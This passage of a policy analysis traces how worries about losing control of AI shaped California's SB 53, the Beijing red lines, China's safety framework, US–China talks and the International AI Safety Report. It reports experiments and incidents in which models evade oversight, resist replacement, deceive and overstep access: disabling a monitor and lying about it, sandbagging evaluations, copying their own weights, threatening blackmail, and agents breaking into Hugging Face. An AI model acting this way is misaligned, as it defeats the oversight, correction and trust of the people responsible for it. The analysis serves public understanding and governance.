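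The California law is clearer than the EU's on internal use. Its definition of catastrophic risk expressly covers a model's development, whereas the Commission and its critics disagree about whether the AI Act protects Europeans from a model still in testing. California officials could therefore learn about a dangerous model from the confidential summaries before its release.

### What was lost and what survived

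| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Required of companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Ability to shut down a model | Required | Dropped |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with disclosure |
| Independent audits | Required | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
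| Whistleblower protection | Included | Kept for employees who deal with safety risks |
| Oversight | A new state board | Existing agencies |
| Identity checks on customers of computing clusters | Required | Dropped |
| Public computing cluster for research | Planned | Kept |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's first penalty could have reached $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, ten times the maximum under SB 53. However, SB 1047's penalties would have applied to models that caused harm or posed an imminent danger to the public, while SB 53's can apply to a missing document or a late report before anything goes wrong. Even so, SB 53's $1 million maximum is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to its heavier duties.

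Some of these cuts came late. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, allowed penalties of up to $10 million, protected contractors who reported dangers, and let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. The committee's analysis lists all four cuts as concessions to opponents, several of whom still wanted further changes.

The concessions won over at least one developer, Anthropic, which supported SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year. Anthropic also pointed out that the bill would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did, which is a good reason to doubt that the law changed their behaviour much at first. Its better argument was that, without a law, developers of more powerful models might be tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure in order to compete.

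### From the working group to the statute

After the veto, Newsom asked three people to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley, Russell's university. They released a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

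SB 53 matches the group's wording most closely on the subject of control. The group warned that sufficiently capable AI systems may develop deceptive behaviour to achieve their objectives, "including circumventing oversight mechanisms", and concluded that developers need to monitor internal testing as well as what they release. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage risks from internal use, including those from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Committee staff quoted the group's warning to explain why the state needed information about unreleased models.

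The warning gives much of the argument about loss of control in one sentence, including a reason for the evasion. The statute, like the European code of practice, describes the evasion but omits the reason for it.

Other recommendations from the group also appear in SB 53. The group advised combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and the law's incident reporting system accepts reports from both developers and the public. The group also noted that a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law, so the statute protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public. The group wanted policymakers to focus on risks beyond those of older technologies such as search engines, and SB 53 excludes harm from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form.

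SB 53 adopted only part of its advice on transparency. The March draft called for disclosure about training data, safety practices, security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. The law deals mainly with safety practices, security practices, and testing before release. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), another California law already required developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data.

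Legislators rejected some of the group's most demanding advice. The group had favoured independent evaluation, arguing in its draft that developers alone could not fully understand the risks of their technology. SB 53 requires companies to say whether they used outside evaluators but does not require them to hire any. The group also warned against basing rules on a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. The final law depends on size more than earlier versions did. A state department can recommend updates to the law's definitions, but only the legislature can make them.

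Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) correctly concludes that SB 53 adopted key elements of the group's report, but the group didn't necessarily originate them. SB 1047 already contained safety plans, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the public computing cluster. The group's clearest contributions were the details of internal oversight and public reporting. It probably mattered just as much that Newsom had asked for evidence and now had a report that recommended legislation.

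The chamber of commerce and its allies, who opposed SB 53, also quoted the report. They used its passage about DeepSeek to argue that the bill covered the wrong companies, and another passage to argue against disclosing too much detail. Anthropic cited the working group in support of the bill.

### Where Russell appears

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and dozens of other organisations registered their support for SB 53. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for legislators from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also mentions the center in a footnote giving the source for a joint statement by Western and Chinese scientists. The scientists wanted governments to set red lines and require the immediate termination of any system that crossed them, including all its copies. SB 53 includes neither measure.

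The committee explained the danger without citing him. It used the same boat-racing example as Narayanan and Kapoor, citing *The Alignment Problem*, a book by the writer Brian Christian. It also compared the problem to "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an enchanted broom obeys an order to fetch water until the house floods. The story illustrates the same problem as that of King Midas.

Legislative staff also described experiments in which models lied to get past a security check, copied themselves to avoid replacement, or threatened blackmail. They noted that all this happened in research settings and that experts disagreed considerably about the risk. They relied on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, for the broader classification of dangers.

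### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, but New York's legislature had already passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The California committee found that the two bills defined risks and incidents similarly. The New York version also required safety frameworks and protected whistleblowers, including contractors. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident and faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

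Those terms predate the amended version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A federal law such as the proposed FRONTIER Act could replace both states' rules.

California removed audits from SB 53, but later state legislation includes them. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits, and California adopted audit laws in September 2026. Audits would address the main weakness of SB 53, which is that the state learns about a model's dangers mainly from the company that built it. They would help more if the auditor could test the model rather than only check that the company followed its own plan.

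### What other states' advisers discussed

California's working group was unusual in taking loss of control seriously. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, searched all 50 states for AI committees that legislatures or governors had set up. They found committees in 31 states and analysed the reports published in 18 of them. They scored how fully each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, such as health and education, and compared the risks with those in a research catalogue that draws on 65 documents.

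None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, though 48% of the documents in the catalogue did. Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm came up in 16% of the reports, compared with 57% of the research documents. The committees were much more interested in bias, and they discussed benefits more fully than risks. Their discussion of government services scored a combined 30 out of 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks.

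The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees. The catalogue contains work chosen for classifying AI risks, whereas many of the committees were asking how their own state governments could use AI. California's entry is a 2023 report on generative AI, not the working group's report. Illinois's task force recommended risk assessments throughout a system's life but did not discuss machines with conflicting goals.

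Migineishvili and colleagues also conclude that industry had disproportionate influence on the committees. Their best evidence is from New Jersey, where 19 of the 35 outside participants came from companies, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. Kentucky's committee heard from Microsoft and Google as well as government representatives. The researchers give no comparable count for all 18 states, and attendance does not show whose advice a committee followed. Companies may have had little to do with the committees' silence about conflicting goals, since the heads of several leading AI developers had publicly warned in 2023 of the risk of extinction from AI.

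## China's safety framework and the scientists' dialogues

In September 2024 China's most influential AI standards committee warned that AI might one day try to seize control from people. Six months earlier Russell, Bengio and several leading Chinese scientists had met in Beijing, agreed on five things that no AI system should do, and presented the list to senior Chinese officials. The scientists may not have prompted the committee's warning, because Chinese officials had their own reasons to want controllable AI and had said they wanted it before the scientists first met.

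### Five dialogues in three years

Russell and Bengio founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with two colleagues from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Andrew Yao has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of the internet company Baidu. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives details of the first four meetings:

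- October 2023, near Oxford: just before the Bletchley summit, participants called for coordinated global action to keep "uncontrolled frontier AI development" from posing unacceptable risks. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, lead author of the off-switch paper, was among the signatories.
- March 2024, Beijing: they agreed the red lines. Hinton signed, as did the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok.
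- September 2024, Venice: they called AI safety a "global public good" and proposed emergency agreements between states, safety assurances from developers, and research into ways of verifying both. One signatory was Cuéllar, who went on to help lead California's working group.
- July 2025, Shanghai: they warned that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They wanted compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that an international body could help verify, and systems that are safe by design.

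The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, instead produced a statement mainly about people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year groups with very few resources would have some hacking capabilities that only states used to have. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds above which a model must undergo testing and its release may have to wait. They also wanted "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", according to the full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The statement mentions loss of control once, near the end, as one of the wider risks ahead.

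Russell, Bengio and Yao signed all five statements, so the change of emphasis probably doesn't mean they had stopped worrying about control. Hackers and terrorists threaten both the United States and China, which makes misuse easier for their governments to discuss.

### The red lines agreed in Beijing

Twenty-four people signed the Beijing statement, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five prohibitions, which the signatories called a non-exhaustive list:

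1. **Replication or improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
2. **Power-seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
3. **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
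4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

Russell had also included replication and hacking among the red lines he gave the US Senate three months earlier. The Beijing list adds power-seeking and deception, which brings it closer to his underlying argument, because he expects a capable machine to use both to avoid correction. The rule on deception also helps enforce the other four, because tests prove little about a model that can hide its abilities.

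Most of these red lines forbid an ability, which is stricter than forbidding an act. A model that could copy itself would cross the line even if it never had. The rule on power-seeking applies only to actions, but it depends on the word "unduly", which the signatories did not define. They admitted that researchers still had to make the red lines testable.

To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. Countries would adopt matching rules, and access to global markets would depend on an international audit of those rules. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

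### What China's framework says about control

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, or TC260, published the first version of its AI safety framework on 9 September 2024. It lists risks and recommends responses. Loss of control is the last risk listed, in a group called "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The official English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) describes a future in which AI acquires outside resources, replicates itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts "to seize control from humans".

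The recommended response is much weaker than the warning. For this risk, TC260 recommends emergency controls on AI systems in important sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. These controls would do nothing about a model that escaped from its developer's laboratory. Elsewhere, TC260 advises users in the same sectors to keep AI under human control, and asks developers for reliable "alignment algorithms" to manage risks to values and ethics.

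Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and describes the danger in nearly the same way. It adds that "leaps" in intelligence beyond expectations cannot be ruled out and could lead to AI "vying with humanity for control", as Jiang (2025) reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* for the state newspaper China Daily. This ties the danger to growing capability, which is part of the control argument. Neither version's warning explains why a more intelligent machine would seek power, and Russell's explanation of why it would does not require self-awareness.

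The larger changes are in the remedies. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. The appendix begins with a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the drafters suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control". Like Europe's stop button, these measures work only if the AI system has not found a way around them.

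The phrase "loss of control" also has several meanings in these documents. In 2024 TC260 used it for ordinary malfunctions caused by misuse or outside attack. In 2025 the drafters wrote of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might obtain it. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. Searching Chinese policy for the phrase would therefore greatly exaggerate how often it concerns Russell's problem.

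### Guidance that could become a standard

Neither version imposes a duty, so a developer could ignore the advice on human control without breaking any law. The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls version 2.0 a "technical document".

However, Chinese guidance can quickly become binding. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would. China has used binding AI rules mainly to control politically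 sensitive content, so labelling was an unsurprising place to start, and a binding rule about machines that resist shutdown would be a bigger departure.

### Did the scientists shape it?

The Beijing statement is the best candidate for influence on the first version. On the second day of that meeting the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", though this is the organisers' own account. The Venice meeting ended only a day before TC260 published, too late to have mattered. The wording overlaps in some places and differs in others:

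| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Closest passage in the framework, September 2024 |
|---|---|
| AI copying or improving itself | AI replicating itself; nothing on self-improvement |
| AI seeking power | AI acquiring resources and seeking power |
| AI helping to design weapons | AI making such weapons easier for non-experts to design and use |
| AI carrying out cyberattacks on its own | People using AI to automate cyberattacks |
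| AI deceiving designers or regulators | Nothing |
| Nothing | AI becoming self-aware |
| Registration above a computing or capability threshold | Registration above a computing or reasoning threshold, or in specific sectors |

The combination of replication, resources and power suggests that the drafters may have used the Beijing list, but they could have found much of it in Omohundro's work and in the White House and G7 texts of 2023, and they could have found computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act. The absence of deception is stronger evidence that they did not use the list, because they would have had to leave out the one red line that protects all the others.

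Version 2.0 came out seven weeks after the Shanghai dialogue, which was mainly about deception. The framework's passage about AI vying for control, where any influence from the dialogue would most likely appear, repeats the 2024 list and does not mention deception. Much of the drafting had probably finished before the dialogue.

The people involved link the dialogues to the framework only indirectly. China's computer emergency response centre organised the work on version 2.0 under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, with help from universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the 2025 dialogue, and one of its researchers, Wang Yingchun, wrote a commentary for the regulator's website praising the new version's focus on human control. Wang did not sign any of the first four statements. Those who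 signed in Shanghai included two staff members of a research academy under China's industry ministry and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who had also signed in Beijing and Venice. These people could have carried ideas from the dialogues to the drafters, but these links don't show that they did.

Chinese officials had also called for human control before the first dialogue issued its statement. In September 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry published ethical norms under which people should be able to suspend an AI system at any time and AI should always remain under human control. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes the same demand, on 18 October 2023. TC260 wrote that its framework was meant to implement that initiative. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the 2021 committee, later signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai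 statements, so some of the ideas in the dialogues may have come from Chinese policy.

The government's motives may differ from the scientists'. Sheehan and Singer observe that AI escaping human control would also escape the Communist Party's control. The party censors chatbots, so it has reason to want AI it can control whether or not it believes Russell's argument. Geopolitechs writes that many scholarly debates on AI governance seem to have had little effect on Chinese policy.

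The framework would probably have called for human control without the dialogues, but they could still have had a smaller effect. Officials can want AI to be controllable without imagining a machine seizing power, and hearing Yao, Hinton and Russell describe that possibility may have made them more willing to put it in writing. The scientists have kept working together elsewhere, for instance on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026).

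### The US–China talks

At the London meeting, the scientists had said that the United States and China bore a particular responsibility to coordinate. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

The U.S. and Chinese announcements were almost identical except for the dialogue's name. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026".

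Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and wanted to rename AI "super intelligence". He wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name too. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry did not confirm this and said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than people, but the White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name of the dialogue is no evidence that either government accepts Russell's argument.

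The agenda is better evidence of concern about control. Before the summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, as reported in Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Such attacks were also the main concern of the London statement. But the Hugging Face break-in, only two months before the summit, gave both governments a more immediate reason to discuss agents and hacking.

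The White House document did not say who would run the channel or which incidents would qualify. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify under Triolo's suggestion, but it was probably not serious enough to be the kind of incident Chan described.

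Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. In the United States, a federal reporting duty is only a proposal, and California's law does not require developers to report a loss of control that injures nobody. Washington might therefore have nothing to pass on to Beijing until it was too late to help. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

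The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported on 11 November that Bessent said the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) gives no date for the November round and mentions no agreement on which incidents either side must disclose.

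## Expert reports commissioned by governments

Countries at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. The resulting International AI Safety Report has had two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. It gives officials a source on loss of control other than campaigners and companies. Legislative staff in California, for example, used it to classify the dangers of AI. But Bengio, Russell and several other contributors have also campaigned for stricter rules, so the report is not entirely separate from the campaigners.

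### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Ninety-six experts produced the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, nominated members of an advisory panel. The nominees included academics, such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and officials, such as the American nominee, Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce.

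A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The writers then sent a combined draft to companies, civil society organisations, the government nominees and a group of senior advisers, and used the comments they thought appropriate.

The governments' nominees give only technical feedback, and the writing team has full discretion over the text. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Bengio's arrangement prevents diplomats from changing the wording, but it also lets a government nominate an expert and then ignore the report. The second edition names all the countries named in the first except the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based.

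Russell is a senior adviser to both editions, one of 32 in 2025 and one of 24 in 2026. Two of the people who disagree with him most clearly also worked on both. Narayanan, who thinks organisations can keep control of AI with fairly ordinary tools, is a senior adviser, and his co-author Kapoor belongs to the writing group.

### How its account of loss of control changed

The first version, published in May 2024, was the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). It calls the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious" and describes the catastrophic scenarios as hypothetical. The report mentions that several hundred AI researchers had signed the statement on extinction risk, but points out that the statement does not explicitly refer to loss of control. Bengio was among the signatories.

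By January 2025 the report described broad agreement that existing AI lacked the capabilities to escape control. Experts disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but considered it severe enough to deserve attention. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage to summarize expert opinion.

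A yearly report soon proved too slow, so in October 2025 the team published the first of a series of shorter updates, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Bengio explained that significant changes could happen within months, and sometimes weeks. New training methods had enabled AI systems to reason step by step and work alone for longer, which also made them harder to oversee.

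The February 2026 edition broadened the definition of loss of control. Previously, the term meant that there was no clear path to regaining control. It now also covers cases where regaining control is possible but "extremely costly". Russell's ransom scenario, in which people could regain control only at an enormous cost, fits the new definition better than the old one.

The 2026 edition also narrows the chapter to *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's efforts to direct them. It covers *passive* loss of control, the gradual handover of decisions described in the British discussion paper, mostly in a footnote and a separate chapter on human autonomy. That chapter includes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The division brings the main chapter closer to Russell's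 argument about machines that resist correction, but it may lead hurried readers to overlook the passive route, which requires much less capable machines.

According to the 2026 edition, active loss of control has three requirements: an AI system must be capable of undermining control, tend to use that capability, and operate somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Much of the evidence on the first two comes from laboratory experiments:

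- Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it.
- Some models scored lower on tests of their capabilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.
- In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers.

The same models failed at other necessary steps. For instance, they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The report concludes that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

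They also report that, since the previous edition, models have become better at finding loopholes in their tests and now regularly recognise that they are being tested, which makes reassuring results less reliable.

Some of the chapter's reassurance is now out of date. In February 2026, it said that agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents divided up the work of breaking into Hugging Face. People regained control, so the chapter's overall conclusion still holds, but the margin of safety is probably smaller than it implies.

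### An argument without Russell's name on it

The 2026 chapter contains most of the argument that people could lose control of AI, including the idea that a system with a badly specified goal may resist shutdown to keep pursuing it. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in human feedback. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

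Bengio and colleagues describe a second source of misalignment, in which a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. This helps answer the objection that nobody writes down an objective for a language model, because a model could acquire an unwanted goal even if its developers made no mistake in what they specified.

The chapter names Turing, Good and Wiener in its history of the concern, while Russell is listed among the senior advisers at the front of the report. An official could easily take the reasoning from this chapter without connecting it to him, so counting mentions of Russell in later laws would underestimate how widely his argument has spread. Crediting him every time an official cites the report would be equally wrong, since the argument is older than his work.

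The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. British ministers who want more evidence before legislating could cite the risk of acting too early, and Russell could cite the risk of waiting. The report recommends no policies and imposes no duties.

### Advice from the OECD and Singapore

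Russell has a more senior role at the OECD, as a co-chair of its expert group on AI futures. In November 2024 the OECD published a report on the group's work, with ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. One of the risks is harm from inadequate methods of aligning AI with people's preferences and values, which is close to Russell's claim that people cannot fully specify what they want. The policy priorities, which governments are free to ignore, include clearer liability rules, restrictions on "red line" uses of AI, and research on alignment.

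The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda rather than an assessment of risk. At a conference in April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries commented on a draft of it by an eight-member planning committee that included Russell and Bengio. It covers technical research and expressly excludes research on AI policy.

Russell's influence is easier to see here than in the International AI Safety Report. Tegmark and colleagues cite *Human Compatible* as one of several sources for the claim that a system rigidly pursuing a badly specified goal may resort to sabotage. They mention the King Midas problem and recommend assistance games as a way for machines to learn goals that people have not fully specified.

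Their section on control begins with ordinary engineering problems. Switching off an AI system can be difficult because it runs on many computers, or because something else has to take over a critical task such as driving. The researchers then discuss systems that try to prevent shutdown, and they call for more work on *corrigibility*, meaning that a system lets an authorised person change its goals or turn it off. They acknowledge that it is hard to ensure, even in theory, that such a system has no incentive to interfere with these actions. The off-switch game addresses this problem under much simpler conditions.

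The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), followed a conference in May 2026. Russell was on the steering committee, and the new edition still cites him and recommends assistance games. However, it adds that people's preferences may be incomplete, or may change under the influence of the machine trying to learn them. It is then unclear what the machine should learn.

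Casper and Mindermann also move closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They treat society's resilience to AI failures as a separate research area and write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A companion report on agents begins with the principle of least privilege and includes interruptibility and human oversight. This combination makes sense because developers can already limit an agent's access without knowing how to give it the right objective.

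On loss of control, the 2026 edition discusses the possibility that people might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, which gets little attention in Russell's argument. Some agents have already earned cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs. The edition reports "credible fears" that AI systems could become something like an invasive species on the internet. It calls for clear red lines that researchers can test, but leaves others to decide what should happen when a system crosses one.

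They are also wary of their own field, because methods that help people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones could allow companies to build systems that nobody can reliably monitor. A government that funds such research to improve safety might therefore speed up the development it is worried about.

### From a researchers' proposal to a minister's foreword

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell and others released a paper on extreme risks from AI. *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024. It describes two ways that people could lose control of AI. AI systems could plot to gain influence, but companies and governments might also hand it to them to keep up with competitors.

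The 25 authors wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared. Developers would have to make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of their plans are acceptable. The authors borrowed this idea from industries such as aviation and medical devices. It would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Russell had asked the US Senate to do.

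They also proposed "if-then" commitments, in which a company states in advance which safety measures it will take if its AI turns out to have a particular dangerous capability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can break into well-defended computer systems until it has added specified safeguards.

This proposal has since appeared in a foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, where India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists "'if-then' safety commitments" among practical ways to reduce serious failures. According to the report, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most capable models in 2025.

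The shared phrase does not prove that the *Science* paper influenced the minister's foreword, because Anthropic had published a policy built on the same principle in September 2023, before the first version of the paper came out. Bengio and colleagues wanted the commitments "to bridge the time until regulations are complete", but by 2026 companies had adopted them much more widely than governments had adopted the regulations meant to follow. Most risk management was still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements.

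The 2025 Singapore agenda lists the *Science* paper among its sources but discusses safety cases only as a method for researchers to improve. The *Science* paper had called on governments to require them. Because the agenda excludes policy, it could hardly repeat that demand, but anyone who read only the agenda would not know that some of its planners had made it.

### When advocates assess the evidence

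It is fair to worry when the same people campaign for rules, assess the evidence for them and advise the governments that would write them. Bengio has asked the US Senate for licensing, supported California's SB 1047, chaired the International AI Safety Report and helped lead the drafting of the European code of practice. Six of the eight members of the 2025 Singapore planning committee co-wrote the extreme-risks paper, as did seven of the 14 on the 2026 steering committee. Sören Mindermann, who also co-wrote the paper, was scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report and a writing coordinator for both Singapore documents.

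This overlap can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Bengio, Russell and Zhang contributed to the *Science* paper, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, and the Singapore Consensus draws on the other two. A minister who found similar warnings in all three might mistake them for independent findings. The experiments cited in these documents are better evidence than the number of documents citing them.

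The conflict of interest is more direct in the 2025 Singapore agenda, because a list of research priorities can affect who gets money. The agenda includes Russell's assistance games and Bengio's "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that would check whether another system's planned actions were safe. It also describes work by a group at MIT, where Max Tegmark, one of the agenda's five writing coordinators, is based. All this research may deserve support, but funders should be aware that some of the people recommending it also work on it.

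Excluding everyone with a public position would solve the problem but do more harm than good, because the remaining panel would probably know less about the subject. Few people understand the most capable models well, and a researcher who concludes that the models are dangerous has good reason to say so. The same rule would exclude Narayanan and Kapoor, who have also argued publicly about what governments should do.

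The International AI Safety Report relies instead on review, recording disagreement and avoiding policy recommendations. Reviewers of the 2026 edition included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as civil society organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. The report names its reviewers, but unlike the UN climate panel's process, the one it describes does not include publishing their comments or the writers' replies. Outsiders therefore cannot see what Narayanan objected to, or whether the writers changed anything as a result.

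In the first edition, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The second edition explains that some experts consider catastrophic loss of control implausible because they expect that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. But the chapter contains no signed dissents and attributes each position to "some" or "others" without estimating how many hold it, so policymakers cannot tell from it whether the sceptics are a small minority or most of the field.

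The report makes no recommendations, which formally separates assessment from advocacy, though Bengio still does both. Its choice of topics also influences policymakers. The first edition had sections on 13 risks, while the second has eight and drops subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. Bengio attributes the narrower scope to extensive consultation and a wish to complement other work, including that of the UN's scientific panel. Loss of control now takes up a larger share of the document, which may make the risk seem more urgent even if the evidence has not changed.

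The report's conclusions are its best defence. If campaigners had captured it, it would probably have exaggerated what AI can do. Both editions instead concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. The events of July 2026 suggest that the second edition was, if anything, too confident about the limits of AI agents.

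## The United Nations, from advisory body to scientific panel

In May 2024 an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General asked 348 experts how worried they were about various harms from AI. Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about AI systems acting on their own in ways nobody intended. In September 2026 a UN scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, warned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Neither body had power over companies or governments.

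### A poll about the next 18 months

The Secretary-General's office proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, but the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence did not start work until October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. A majority of members supported its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), and none had to endorse every point.

In the poll, experts from 68 countries rated their concern about harm in 14 areas over the following 18 months. Unintended autonomous action by AI systems, including loss of human control, was one of two areas in which fewer than half of them were concerned or very concerned.

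The poll measured how soon experts expected harm more than how bad they thought it might be. The 18 months it covered ended in November 2025, so an expert who thought AI might escape human control in 2030, with terrible results, could consistently have given a low rating. The less worried respondents did fairly well on timing, because the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in began about six months after the period ended.

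Eighteen months was an odd period to forecast for a body that was deciding which institutions the world would need. It recommended a scientific panel in September 2024, but the panel had no members until February 2026, by which time the forecast period had ended.

The advisory body wrote that nobody understands the inner workings of AI well enough to control its outputs fully or predict how it will develop. This explanation is much like the one in the Bletchley Declaration and just as vague about what might go wrong.

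### Why there was no international agency

Some people wanted the UN to create an agency for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The advisory body discussed the idea but did not recommend it.

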